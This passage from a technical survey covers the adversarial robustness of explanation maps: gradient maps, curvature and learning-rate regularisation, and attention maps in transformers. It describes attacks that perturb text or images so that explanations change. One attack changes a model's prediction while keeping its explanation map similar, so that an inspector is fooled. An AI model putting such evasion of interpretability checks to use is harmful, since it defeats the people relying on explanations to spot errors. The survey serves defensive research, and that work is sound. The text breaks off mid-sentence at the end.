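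Training with softplus from the start avoids this mismatch, since the network that makes the prediction is also the one explained. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski and colleagues trained convolutional networks this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. Accuracy stayed about the same at β = 5 and β = 10 and fell slightly when β was below 5, while the explanations became steadily more stable as β decreased. This option matters less for transformers, which usually already have a smooth activation, GELU.

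### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad leaves the network alone. Its average over N noisy copies of the input is

h(x) = (1/N) Σₖ ∇S(x − εₖ)

A single ReLU shows the connection to softplus. Its slope is 0 for noisy copies of x below zero and 1 for copies above, so the average slope is the share of copies above zero, which rises smoothly as x increases. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a one-layer network and a suitable noise distribution, which closely resembles a normal distribution, the average gradient over infinitely many copies equals the gradient of the softplus network. More noise corresponds to a lower β.

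The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, although the two methods gave visually similar maps there and were about equally resistant to manipulation. SmoothGrad typically needs a forward and backward pass for each of 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input, so each explanation takes 10 to 50 times as much computation. It has the advantage of working on the trained network as it is, but like post-hoc softplus, it gives an average gradient over a neighbourhood rather than the gradient at the input itself.

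### Shrinking the weights and the Hessian

The Hessian depends on the weights as well as the activations. For a fully connected network with two layers, softplus activations and weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the bound that Dombrowski and colleagues derive becomes

‖H‖ ≤ (β/4)(‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖ + ‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖²)

If both matrices have norm 2, the bracket is 8 + 16 = 24. If both have norm 1, it is 2, so halving the weights lowers the bound by a factor of 12. With more layers, the products get longer and halving the weights lowers the bound even more. This bound is infinite for ReLU, because its β is effectively infinite, but a version for ReLU that depends only on the weights has also been proven.

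Weight decay is the usual way to keep weights small. At each training step it subtracts a small multiple of every weight:

w → w − α(∂L/∂w + λw)

where L is the loss (the error that training minimises), α is the learning rate (the size of the steps) and λ is the strength of the decay. This costs almost nothing, and many people use it anyway to improve accuracy on new data. On CIFAR-10, a λ between 0.00005 and 0.005 made explanations significantly more stable at comparable accuracy. Above 0.01, accuracy dropped sharply.

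A more direct approach adds the squared Hessian norm to the loss, as ζ‖H‖². Computing H exactly would take one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a 32 × 32 colour image. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate ‖H‖² by drawing a vector v of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. The expected value of ‖Hv‖² is ‖H‖², and computing Hv takes only two backward passes. For the two-feature example, Hv = (5v₂, 5v₁), so ‖Hv‖² = 25(v₁² + v₂²), which averages 50, the value of ‖H‖². The method requires smooth activations, because differentiating a ReLU network twice gives zero.

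They tested all three techniques separately and together. The table below gives the Pearson correlation between the explanation of a test image and the explanation of the same image with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 2.5% of the pixel range).

| Explanation method | Original network | All three techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
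| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

*Mean correlations on CIFAR-10, from Dombrowski and colleagues.*

These improvements are large, and moderate settings don't necessarily reduce accuracy. But the test used random noise, so it doesn't show how well the same networks would resist a directed search for perturbations.

### Training against small changes

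Explicit curvature regularization (ECR) penalises the size of the input gradient:

L + λ‖∇ₓ log p(y | x)‖²

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Despite its name, ECR penalises a first derivative and not a second. The rationale is that in a trained network, the gradient multiplied by itself often makes up most of the Hessian, so shrinking one shrinks the other. A smaller gradient doesn't automatically have a steadier direction, though. If a model's score were half as large everywhere, its gradient and Hessian would both halve, and R would stay exactly the same. To lower R, the penalty has to change the function's shape as well as its scale. Training also has to differentiate the gradient again, and Mehrpanah and colleagues report that this made it about four times slower.

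Adversarial training computes the loss on inputs altered to raise it as much as possible within a distance ε. For small ε, the worst loss is roughly L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖, so the effect is similar to a gradient penalty. The alterations are chosen for their effect on the prediction, so any improvement in the explanation is a side effect. The simplest version needs an extra forward and backward pass to find each alteration, and stronger versions need one for every step of the search.

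Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does the same thing to the weights. It looks for weights θ whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to them:

minimise over θ: max L(θ + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes two forward and two backward passes per training step. It favours flat minima, where the loss changes little as the weights move. But a gradient explanation depends on how the network responds to changes in its input, so SAM can stabilise a gradient map only if flatness with respect to the weights carries over to the input.

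### Widening the gaps between features

People who read an explanation often look only at the few highest-ranked features. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, therefore train the network to keep the top k features well ahead of the rest. Their method, R2ET, minimises

L − λ₁ Σ (Iᵢ − Iⱼ) + λ₂‖H‖

The sum runs over all pairs with feature i in the top k and feature j outside it, and I is the gradient for each feature. The second term widens the gaps between the paired features' gradients, and the third slows the changes that could close those gaps.

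They justify this with a lower bound on the average gap along the path from the original input to an altered one. If the alteration is no larger than ε, the average is at least

(Iᵢ − Iⱼ) − (ε/2)‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖

where Hᵢ is row i of the Hessian. In the two-feature example, the gap at the start is 0.5, the rows differ by 7.07 and the step is 0.141, so the bound is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. That is also the actual average, since the gap goes from 0.5 to −0.5. Had it started at 1.5 with the same Hessian, it would have ended at 0.5 and the ranking would have survived. The bound depends only on the original input, so training doesn't need to search for altered ones. Adversarial training with M search steps would cost about M times as much.

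Chen and colleagues compared R2ET with most of the earlier techniques. Their attack was designed to push features out of the top k without changing the predicted class, and the table gives the percentage of top-k features that stayed there. They used k = 8 for Adult and COMPAS, which are tables of personal data, and k = 50 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are images, and ADHD, which is a set of graphs.

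| Training | Adult | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.6 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Weight decay | 91.7 | 87.7 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 47.6 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Hessian penalty (estimated) | 87.1 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| Adversarial training | 68.4 | 84.2 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| R2ET | 92.1 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
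| R2ET, gaps only | 97.5 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 |

*Percentage of top-k features that survived the attack, from Chen and colleagues.*

No technique is best on every dataset. Softplus does very well on the tables of personal data but barely helps on images, where the Hessian penalty makes a big difference. Chen and colleagues argue that minimising the Hessian alone is insufficient. The results on Adult, COMPAS and ADHD are consistent with this, but on the two image datasets the Hessian penalty does about as well as full R2ET. Adversarial training does poorly in these experiments, though Chen and colleagues used a low-compute version with a single search step, which they acknowledge can be unreliable.

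They also ran an attack that maximised the squared distance between the two maps instead of targeting the ranking. On ADHD, the undefended network kept 81.1% of its top features under this attack, compared with 45.5% under the ranking attack. A defence can therefore look much better than it is if it is tested with an attack that doesn't target the measure of success.

### Implicit curvature regularization

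Mehrpanah and colleagues propose implicit curvature regularization (ICR), which adds nothing to the loss or the architecture. ICR uses ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and sets the learning rate just below the point where training breaks down. Their Proposition 1 connects the learning rate to input curvature in two steps.

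The first step concerns the weights. Suppose a model has one weight θ and its loss is ½aθ², where a is the curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate η replaces θ with (1 − ηa)θ at each step. This shrinks towards the minimum only if a is below 2/η, because otherwise each step overshoots by more than the last. With η = 0.005, training can settle in a minimum with curvature up to 400. With η = 0.5, the limit is 4. For SGD with many weights and a squared-error loss, Mehrpanah and colleagues use a result from Wu and Su (2023), which limits the sum of the curvatures over all directions:

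tr(G_θ) ≤ 2/η

G_θ approximates the Hessian with respect to the weights using only first derivatives, and tr denotes the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The second step goes from the weights to the input. In a model that just computes z = wx, with w = 2 and x = 4, raising x by 0.1 increases z by 0.2. So does raising w by 0.05. A model whose output barely responds to small changes in its weights therefore can't respond strongly to small changes in its input, and the exchange rate depends on the sizes of x and w. For a deep network, Mehrpanah and colleagues collect these exchange rates over the layers in a quantity c(x). It is large when the signals entering each layer are large compared with the layer's weights and with how fast those signals change with the input. Combining the two steps gives

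λₘₐₓ(Gₓ) ≤ tr(G_θ)/c(x) ≤ 2/(η c(x))

where λₘₐₓ(Gₓ) is the largest curvature with respect to the input, under the same approximation. Strictly, the second step holds on average over the data. A higher learning rate lowers this ceiling, provided c(x) doesn't fall.

Proposition 1 makes three assumptions:

- Training is close to convergence, in a region where SGD is stable.
- The loss is twice differentiable with respect to both the weights and the input.
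- c(x) does not decrease as the learning rate rises.

They checked the third assumption by measuring c(x) in a three-layer network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and it did increase with the learning rate. In the same network, higher learning rates lowered sensitivity well before convergence, so the first assumption may be stricter than necessary. The second assumption fails at the kinks of a ReLU network. They point out that computing attributions from log-probabilities gives non-zero second derivatives even with ReLU, but this only adds curvature between the kinks and doesn't remove the kinks themselves. They also say that the argument may not hold for adaptive optimisers, which set a separate step size for each weight. This is a serious restriction because most large transformers are trained with adaptive optimisers.

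Even under these assumptions, a lower limit reduces the curvature only if the curvature was near the limit to begin with. If the curvature was 3 at a learning rate of 0.005, where the limit is 400, then raising the rate to 0.5 lowers the limit to 4 but need not change the curvature. Mehrpanah and colleagues respond that in practice the trace closely follows 2/η, which is an empirical observation and not part of the proof.

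The other gap is that the proposition bounds only part of the Hessian of a log-probability. One part of this Hessian comes from converting scores to probabilities, and the other comes from the curvature of the scores themselves. The proof keeps the first part and drops the second because the second is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of its prediction, but the first is also close to zero in that case.

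With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p)∇m, where p is the probability of the predicted class and m is the difference between the two scores. If the scores are linear near the input, ∇m is constant, so a small change to the input changes the map's magnitude but not its direction. The part of the Hessian that the proof bounds then has no effect on R. With more classes it can have some effect, because changing the probabilities changes how the classes' gradients are weighted. Proposition 1 therefore gives a reason to expect smaller input gradients at high learning rates, but the evidence for a lower R comes mainly from the experiments.

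### How the techniques compare on Imagenette

The main experiments used ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, a 12-layer image transformer, both trained from scratch on Imagenette. For ICR, Mehrpanah and colleagues raised ResNet50's learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5. The transformer became unstable when they used one high rate for the whole network. They traced the instability to the final classifier, where curvature grows with the squared length of the input vector, which tends to be long in transformers. They therefore used a rate of 0.1 for the transformer's body and 0.01 for its classifier, compared with 0.001 in the baseline.

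| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 R | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation, before training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation, after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| ECR | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| SAM | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| ICR | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

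*Accuracy and sensitivity of plain gradient maps, from Mehrpanah and colleagues. Lower R is more robust.*

ICR cut ResNet50's sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy by six points, with essentially no extra training time. ECR achieved about the same stability and slightly higher accuracy, but training took roughly four times as long. ICR also made other explanation methods more stable on ResNet50. It lowered the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients from 0.10 to 0.05 and that of Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from a late layer, from 0.22 to 0.05.

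The baseline probably makes ICR look better than it is. Mehrpanah and colleagues set the baseline's learning rate to 0.005 because several of the other techniques diverge at higher rates, and they used that rate for everything except ICR. ICR's six-point gain in accuracy suggests that this rate was too low for ResNet50. Someone who tunes the learning rate for accuracy may already have much of ICR's benefit. The adversarial training was also very mild, with an ε of 0.0001 on inputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so its score of 0.21 is weak evidence of what stronger versions can do.

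The baseline and ICR transformers used ReLU so that the comparison could include the effect of a smoother activation. Image transformers normally use GELU, and the row for smoothing before training is the GELU model. Its sensitivity at the low learning rate was 0.07, the same as ICR's. The drop from 0.11 to 0.07 with ICR is therefore an improvement on an unusual transformer, and we can't tell from this how much ICR would add to a standard one.

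Results on smaller datasets were mixed. On CIFAR-10, ICR reduced sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24 in a smaller ResNet and from 0.29 to 0.15 in a small transformer. ECR raised the ResNet's sensitivity to above 0.5. On STL-10, which has little labelled training data, ICR reduced sensitivity from 0.27 to 0.16 in a ResNet but only from 0.69 to 0.65 in a transformer.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also repeated the Imagenette test with random changes to the input instead of a directed search for the worst change. Average sensitivity was 0.23 for the baseline and 0.15 for ICR on ResNet50, and 0.05 and 0.01 on the transformer. The ICR result on ResNet50 is odd because the directed search found only 0.10. ECR and both kinds of smoothing show the same reversal on ResNet50, but the baseline does not. The largest change within a given distance can't be smaller than the average one, so either the random changes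 to the input were larger than those used in the search, or the search missed the maximum.

The search may be unreliable. It took ten steps of size 0.01 within an allowed radius of 1, so if each step had length 0.01, it covered at most a tenth of the distance. It also had no information about the kinks in a ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues switched to a smooth copy of the network for this reason in 2019, but Mehrpanah and colleagues skip that step because log-probabilities already give the search a non-zero derivative to follow. ICR probably makes ResNet50's gradient maps more stable, since the results of both tests suggest this, but the sixfold reduction is likely an overestimate.

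## How far attention maps move when the input changes slightly

Small edits to the input can change attention maps even if the predicted label stays the same. Ivankay and colleagues showed this for text classifiers in 2022, using the synonym attack from the earlier example about Romania. It's less clear whether attention maps change as much as gradient maps do. Most later studies either measured other kinds of map or let the prediction change, and when the prediction changes, a change in the map may be appropriate.

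### Synonym replacement in text

The attack, TextExplanationFooler (TEF), replaces words with near-synonyms to change the map as much as possible. Ivankay and colleagues ran it on two datasets of film reviews, one of Yelp reviews, one of short news items, and one of longer articles labelled reliable or unreliable. For each dataset, they trained six classifiers: a convolutional network, an LSTM, an LSTM with a single attention layer, and three fine-tuned transformers of similar size (BERT and the later RoBERTa and XLNet). They computed plain gradient maps and Integrated Gradients for all six classifiers, and attention maps for the four that have attention.

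TEF could replace up to 40% of the words. As a baseline, Ivankay and colleagues also replaced random words with random synonyms. TEF lowered the correlation between the original and new maps significantly more than the baseline did, for every dataset, classifier and kind of map. So attention maps have the same basic weakness as gradient maps. A directed search finds edits that change both kinds of map much more than random edits do.

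None of the six classifiers had clearly more robust gradient maps than the others. But Ivankay and colleagues say that the transformers' self-attention "seems to be more robust" than the non-transformer models and explanations. This tentative observation is the main evidence from text that attention maps might be less fragile than gradient maps.

Part of the apparent advantage could come from TEF's use of Pearson correlation to measure change. The separator token gets much of the attention in BERT's middle layers, and TEF does not replace it because it has no synonyms. Suppose a head gives the separator a weight of 0.90 and four words 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. After the edit, the separator still has 0.90 and the words have 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06. The Pearson correlation over all five tokens is 0.996, but over the four words alone it is −0.53. Someone reading the heatmap for the words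 would see a very different explanation, even though the five-token correlation indicates almost no change. Ivankay and colleagues also report rank correlations and top-k overlap, which a single large weight distorts less.

The edits are not always slight, either. TEF most often replaced "reuters" with "goldman", "oil" with "tar", and "movie" with "cinematographic". The similarity in meaning between the original and edited texts stayed above 0.7 out of 1 in most cases, but that evidently allows substitutions that few people would accept. If a news item mentions Goldman instead of Reuters, a different map isn't necessarily a mistake. This objection applies equally to gradient maps and attention maps, so it weakens the evidence that either is fragile.

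Texts that TEF had altered to disrupt one map also disrupted the maps of other classifiers and other explanation methods. With about a tenth of the words replaced, some of these texts lowered the correlation by about 0.4 more than random replacement did, though they lowered it less than texts altered specifically to disrupt the map being tested. Even a fixed list of common replacements, applied without access to the classifier, lowered the correlations. Some of the instability therefore seems to depend on which words change, not only on the model or method.

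### Later layers are less stable

Ivankay and colleagues also attacked each of BERT's 144 attention heads separately, replacing up to 20% of the words. Attention weights tended to change more in later layers than in earlier ones, and heads within the same layer were about equally robust. They left a theoretical analysis for future work.

One possible reason is that, in a transformer's first layer, the score between two words depends only on those words and their positions, so replacing a third word can't change it. In the earlier example, where only the score of "plot" rose, the weight on "drags" stayed at 7.39 times the weight on "the". When an edit replaces at most a fifth of the words, most of the ratios between first-layer weights must stay exactly the same.

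This protection disappears after the first layer because every position now contains some information from the replaced word. One replacement can then alter every query and key, and so every score. Attention maps in later layers can therefore change more, but how much more depends on the trained model, which could still respond weakly to the replacement.

Late layers are less stable than early ones, which matters because people often plot the last layer, the one closest to the prediction. Rollout includes both early and late layers, so we can't infer its robustness from the results for individual heads.

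The same is true of maps that average over heads. Ivankay and colleagues attacked the heads one at a time because they expected the effects to average out across all of them. For example, one head's weights on two words might change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) while another's change from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2). Each head has reversed its ranking, but the average is (0.5, 0.5) before and after, so an averaged map can be robust even though the heads behind it are not.

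### Edits that are harder to notice

Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, addressed unnatural replacements. They used the same datasets, classifiers and kinds of map, but took their replacements from a language model that predicts missing words from context. They again required the predicted label to stay the same.

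They also changed the definition of robustness to take account of how much the text changed:

k = max (distance between the two maps) / (distance between the two texts)

A high k means that a small edit can change the map a lot. In one example, a news item says Intel is planning to "introduce a chip". The new attack changed this to "launch a specification", while TEF changed it to "insert a dies". The correlation between the original and new maps was almost the same for both, at 0.27 and 0.28. But the new attack preserved the meaning much better, with a similarity of 0.98 compared with 0.91, so its k was 20 and TEF's was 4.

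The new attack raised the estimate of k by about 30% to 50% for most combinations of classifier and map, across the range of edits, when Ivankay and colleagues measured text distance by meaning. The increase was 50% to 150% when they measured it by how much less predictable the text became to a language model. The earlier study had evidently underestimated how fragile most of these maps were. Since k is a ratio, part of the increase comes from smaller changes to the text and part from larger changes to the maps. Ivankay and colleagues describe the increase across all 16 combinations, so we can't tell from it whether attention or gradients fared worse.

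The Intel example also shows how loose the condition on the prediction is. The label stayed at "Sci/Tech", but the classifier's confidence in it rose from 0.78 to 0.95. Kiourti and colleagues would not count the change in the map as a clear failure, because the model's output also changed considerably.

Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) give more concrete figures in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, but only for gradient explanations. They applied four kinds of edit to 872 sentences from film reviews and measured how much the Integrated Gradients map of a RoBERTa classifier changed. They counted an edit as a successful attack if the label stayed the same and the similarity between the maps before and after the edit fell below a threshold.

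| Edit | Average number of words changed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Inflection (such as a change of tense) | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

*Attacks on Integrated Gradients, from Atmakuri and colleagues.*

In the two most effective attacks, changing fewer than two words was usually enough to disrupt the gradient-based explanation. But Atmakuri and colleagues chose to misspell the word with the highest score, and they suggest that its score then spread to the other words. The new explanation could be correct if the model no longer recognises "astoumding" and relies on the rest of the sentence. The deletion attack targeted the words with the lowest scores, so it's unsurprising that it changed the explanation less. The results show that gradient-based explanations can be fragile on a transformer, but they include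 no attention maps for comparison.

### Medical images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested explanations on skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays, using four convolutional networks and four image transformers. Their directed attack could change each pixel value by at most 2/255 and had to preserve the predicted label. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen images for each explanation method.

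Repetto and colleagues tested two methods on the transformers, neither of which displays attention weights directly. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with its own rules for passing scores back through attention layers. LibraGrad modifies a transformer's backward pass so that gradient methods give better maps, and they combined it with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. Their study therefore shows how stable some explanations of image transformers are, but it doesn't directly measure the stability of raw attention or rollout.

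One measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two maps. Another, called agreement, blurs both maps slightly before comparing them, so that a small shift in position affects the score less. Both measures equal 1 for identical maps.

| Map and network | Skin: agreement | Skin: SSIM | Retina: agreement | Retina: SSIM | Chest: agreement | Chest: SSIM |
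|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, ViT | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| LibraGrad, ViT | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Plain gradient, ResNet50 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad, ResNet50 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

*Similarity of maps before and after a directed attack, from Repetto and colleagues. Higher is more robust.*

AttnLRP was much more stable than LibraGrad on the same transformer, so the choice of method alone makes a large difference. AttnLRP's advantage over the plain gradient map may come partly from the transformer, because the two maps were measured on different networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that plain gradient maps were far more stable on a transformer than on ResNet50.

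SSIM also tends to be higher for maps that are blank over most of the image, because two such maps match wherever both are close to zero. This may be why AttnLRP's lead over LibraGrad is smaller for agreement. Repetto and colleagues conclude that AttnLRP was more robust on all three of their measures (the third is the distance between the maps). In at least one case, skin lesions with a transformer called DeiT, LibraGrad had the higher agreement, at 0.76 compared with 0.70 for AttnLRP.

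The study also tested ordinary image corruption, without requiring the prediction to stay the same. On skin lesions, reducing the contrast lowered ViT's accuracy only from 93% to 92%, but the SSIM of its AttnLRP maps fell to 0.87. This is fairly good evidence that the maps can change without a change in the prediction. JPEG compression and speckle noise lowered SSIM further, to 0.76 and 0.72, but accuracy also fell, to 80% and 79%, so some of those maps must have changed along with the prediction. LibraGrad had higher agreement than AttnLRP under all three kinds of corruption, whereas AttnLRP had higher SSIM, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the measure.

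### When the prediction changes too

In *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (AAAI 2026), Zheng, Li and Liu presented an attack called A-SAGE, which alters a photograph so that an image transformer misclassifies it and the explanation changes too. They tested it on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and let each pixel value change by up to 16/255, eight times the limit in the medical study.

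Zheng and colleagues compared AttnLRP maps before and after the attack by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The values clustered around 0 for every model they attacked directly. AttnLRP scores can be negative, so positive and negative products in the cosine calculation can cancel. Softmax attention weights are all positive, so the similarity between two attention maps is always above 0. The paper shows attention heatmaps as examples, but its measurements are of AttnLRP maps.

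Because the prediction also changes, the result doesn't show that the explanation is fragile in the sense used here. In one example, a model mistakes an espresso for eggnog, and its attention moves from the dark liquid to the white froth. Zheng and colleagues call this a fabricated explanation, but if the attack made the model rely on the froth, a map highlighting the froth correctly explains the wrong answer. The percentages they emphasise, such as 79.4% on ViT-B, count changed predictions rather than changed maps.

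The reverse attack keeps the map in place while changing the prediction. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation*, did this with nine image transformers and 1,000 ImageNet images. They used maps from the gradient-weighted relevance method of Chefer and colleagues and from IA-RED², which trains small modules inside the transformer to score how informative each patch is.

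With full access to the model, attacks that tried to change the prediction while keeping the attention map similar always changed the prediction. The overlap between the original and new maps still exceeded 0.8, measured as the area that both highlight divided by the area that either highlights. An attack that tried only to change the prediction gave an overlap of about 0.4. So changing the prediction usually changes the map a good deal, but an attacker can keep the map similar.

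Abdukhamidov and colleagues' attack changes a transformer's prediction while keeping its explanation map similar. A robustness score based only on the maps would be high, but they treat the result as a security failure because someone who checks the explanation sees no sign that the answer is wrong. The attack also worked on transformers with adversarial training, where it changed 83% to 97% of predictions and kept the overlap between maps at about 0.8. These results don't show whether adversarial training makes explanations more stable when the prediction stays the same.

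### Comparing the measurements

Of the studies here, only the two by Ivankay and colleagues measured both raw attention weights and gradient maps while holding the label fixed. Their transformers have about 109 to 125 million parameters and only classify text, so the results may not apply to large generative language models or to models that combine text and images. For image transformers, the three studies above measured relevance scores, modified gradients or learned patch scores. The direct comparison of attention with gradients in these models comes from the experiments of Mehrpanah and colleagues.

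| Study | Models | Kind of map | Prediction fixed? | Result against gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivankay and colleagues, TEF | Three transformers, three other text classifiers | Attention, plain gradient, Integrated Gradients | Yes, label only | All changed; transformer attention seemed more robust |
| Ivankay and colleagues, language-model replacements | The same six types | The same three | Yes, label only | Most more fragile than TEF suggested; no ranking of attention and gradients |
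| Atmakuri and colleagues | RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients | Yes, label only | Gradient-based map only |
| Repetto and colleagues | Four image transformers, four convolutional networks | AttnLRP and LibraGrad on transformers; gradient methods on the others | Directed attack: label only. Natural noise: no | AttnLRP mostly more robust than LibraGrad under directed attack |
| Zheng and colleagues | Image transformers | AttnLRP | No, changed on purpose | No comparison |
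| Abdukhamidov and colleagues | Nine image transformers | Gradient-weighted relevance, IA-RED² | No, changed on purpose | No comparison; maps kept similar on purpose |

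## Why softmax attention does not follow the curvature account

Lowering input curvature steadies a gradient map because the map is itself a derivative of the output. The model computes an attention map on the way to the prediction, so the map's rate of change is a first derivative of the attention weights, not a second derivative of the output. For a small input change δ,

change in the gradient map ≈ Hδ

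change in the attention map ≈ (∂a/∂x)δ

where H is the Hessian of the model's score and a is a row of attention weights.

A layer with two tokens is enough to separate the two quantities. Let c₁ and c₂ again be the scores that the classifier would give to each token alone, and suppose a small input change affects only the attention weights. The output is

s = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ = c₂ + (c₁ − c₂)a₁

and its Hessian is (c₁ − c₂) times the Hessian of a₁. Training that lowers the curvature of s might make a₁ respond more gently to the input, but it might also just bring c₁ and c₂ closer together. Equal scores would, as before, keep the output constant however much a₁ changes.

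Explicit curvature regularization and adversarial training come closer to stabilising attention maps because they penalise the output's first derivative. Here that derivative is (c₁ − c₂)∇a₁, which includes the rate of change of the attention weight, ∇a₁. But training can shrink the derivative by reducing c₁ − c₂ instead of ∇a₁, so these techniques may make attention maps more robust but do not guarantee it.

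*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) separates the same two routes in a full multi-head layer. An input change can alter the value vectors or the attention weights, and the paper's bound on the layer's response has a term for each. Both terms contain the norm of the value matrix, so halving that matrix in every head halves the bound but leaves the layer's attention weights unchanged.

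### Scores, weights and the scale of the queries and keys

If z is the row of scores that goes into softmax, the matrix of first derivatives (the Jacobian) is

∂a/∂z = diag(a) − aaᵀ

Raising the score of token j by a small amount h changes its own weight by aⱼ(1 − aⱼ)h and every other weight aᵢ by −aᵢaⱼh. In the earlier row, with 0.09 on "the", 0.24 on "plot" and 0.67 on "drags", raising the score of "plot" by 0.1 adds about 0.018 to its weight. About 0.016 of that comes from "drags" and 0.002 from "the".

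Softmax on its own dampens changes. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the distance between two rows of weights is never more than half the distance between their scores. A large change in an attention map therefore needs a large change in the scores. For the token at position i, the score of token j is

zⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ / √d

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. If xⱼ changes by δ, the score changes by xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ δ / √d, so doubling both matrices makes the score respond four times as strongly. Weight decay shrinks these matrices directly and so has an obvious route to the attention map. Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation does not touch them.

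Larger matrices also spread the scores apart, which tends to give one token almost all the weight. Then aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) is close to zero for every token, and small changes in the scores barely change the weights. Whether larger matrices make the map more or less stable depends on which effect is stronger.

With two tokens, the weight on the first is

a = sigmoid(σm) = 1 / (1 + e^(−σm))

The margin m is the first token's lead in score when the weight scale σ is 1. The derivative of a with respect to m is σa(1 − a). In each row of the table below, m falls by 0.2.

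| Weight scale σ | Margin m | Weight on token 1 | Entropy before | Change in the map (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to −0.1 | 0.52 to 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.1 to −0.1 | 0.88 to 0.12 | 0.37 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.71 to 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.9 to 0.7 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At the larger scale, the map changes 15 times as much as at the smaller scale when the two tokens are nearly tied, but by only about one millionth when the first token is well ahead. Entropy is lower at the larger scale in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

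For longer rows, Emadi gives an exact formula. Suppose each score may change by at most a small amount h. The largest possible total change in the weights, adding up the absolute changes, is θh, where

θ = 4 max p(S)(1 − p(S))

The maximum is over all groups S of tokens, and p(S) is the group's combined weight. θ is 1 if some group holds exactly half the weight, and 0 only if one token holds all of it. In a row of 197 tokens where two tokens have weight 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 out of a possible 5.28, but θ is 1, about the same as for a uniform row.

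Multiplying the scores of "the", "plot" and "drags" by different factors shows both effects in one row. The last column is θ times the factor because the factor also multiplies any change in the original scores.

| Scores multiplied by | Weights | Entropy | Largest total change per unit change in the original scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19, 0.31, 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
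| 2 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Entropy falls all the way down the table, while the possible change rises and then falls.

This also explains why two papers on training seem to conflict. In *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2025) warn that sharpening softmax makes its derivatives large, so tiny changes in the scores can have big effects. Their example is a row in which the top two scores are almost equal and swap places. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) warns that when attention is too concentrated, every entry of the softmax Jacobian is almost zero. Both are right, because sharp softmax is very sensitive in rows where the top scores are close and insensitive in rows where one score is far ahead.

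### The entropy argument

Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the difference between gradient and attention maps by entropy. Their Proposition 1, on learning rates, concerns the input curvature. Their Proposition 2 concerns Entₘᵢₙ, the lowest entropy that an attention layer can reach. They define the sensitivity of an attention map A as

R(A) = max ‖A′ − A‖₂, over maps A′ with entropy above Entₘᵢₙ

and claim that R(A) decreases as Entₘᵢₙ increases. The proof is short:

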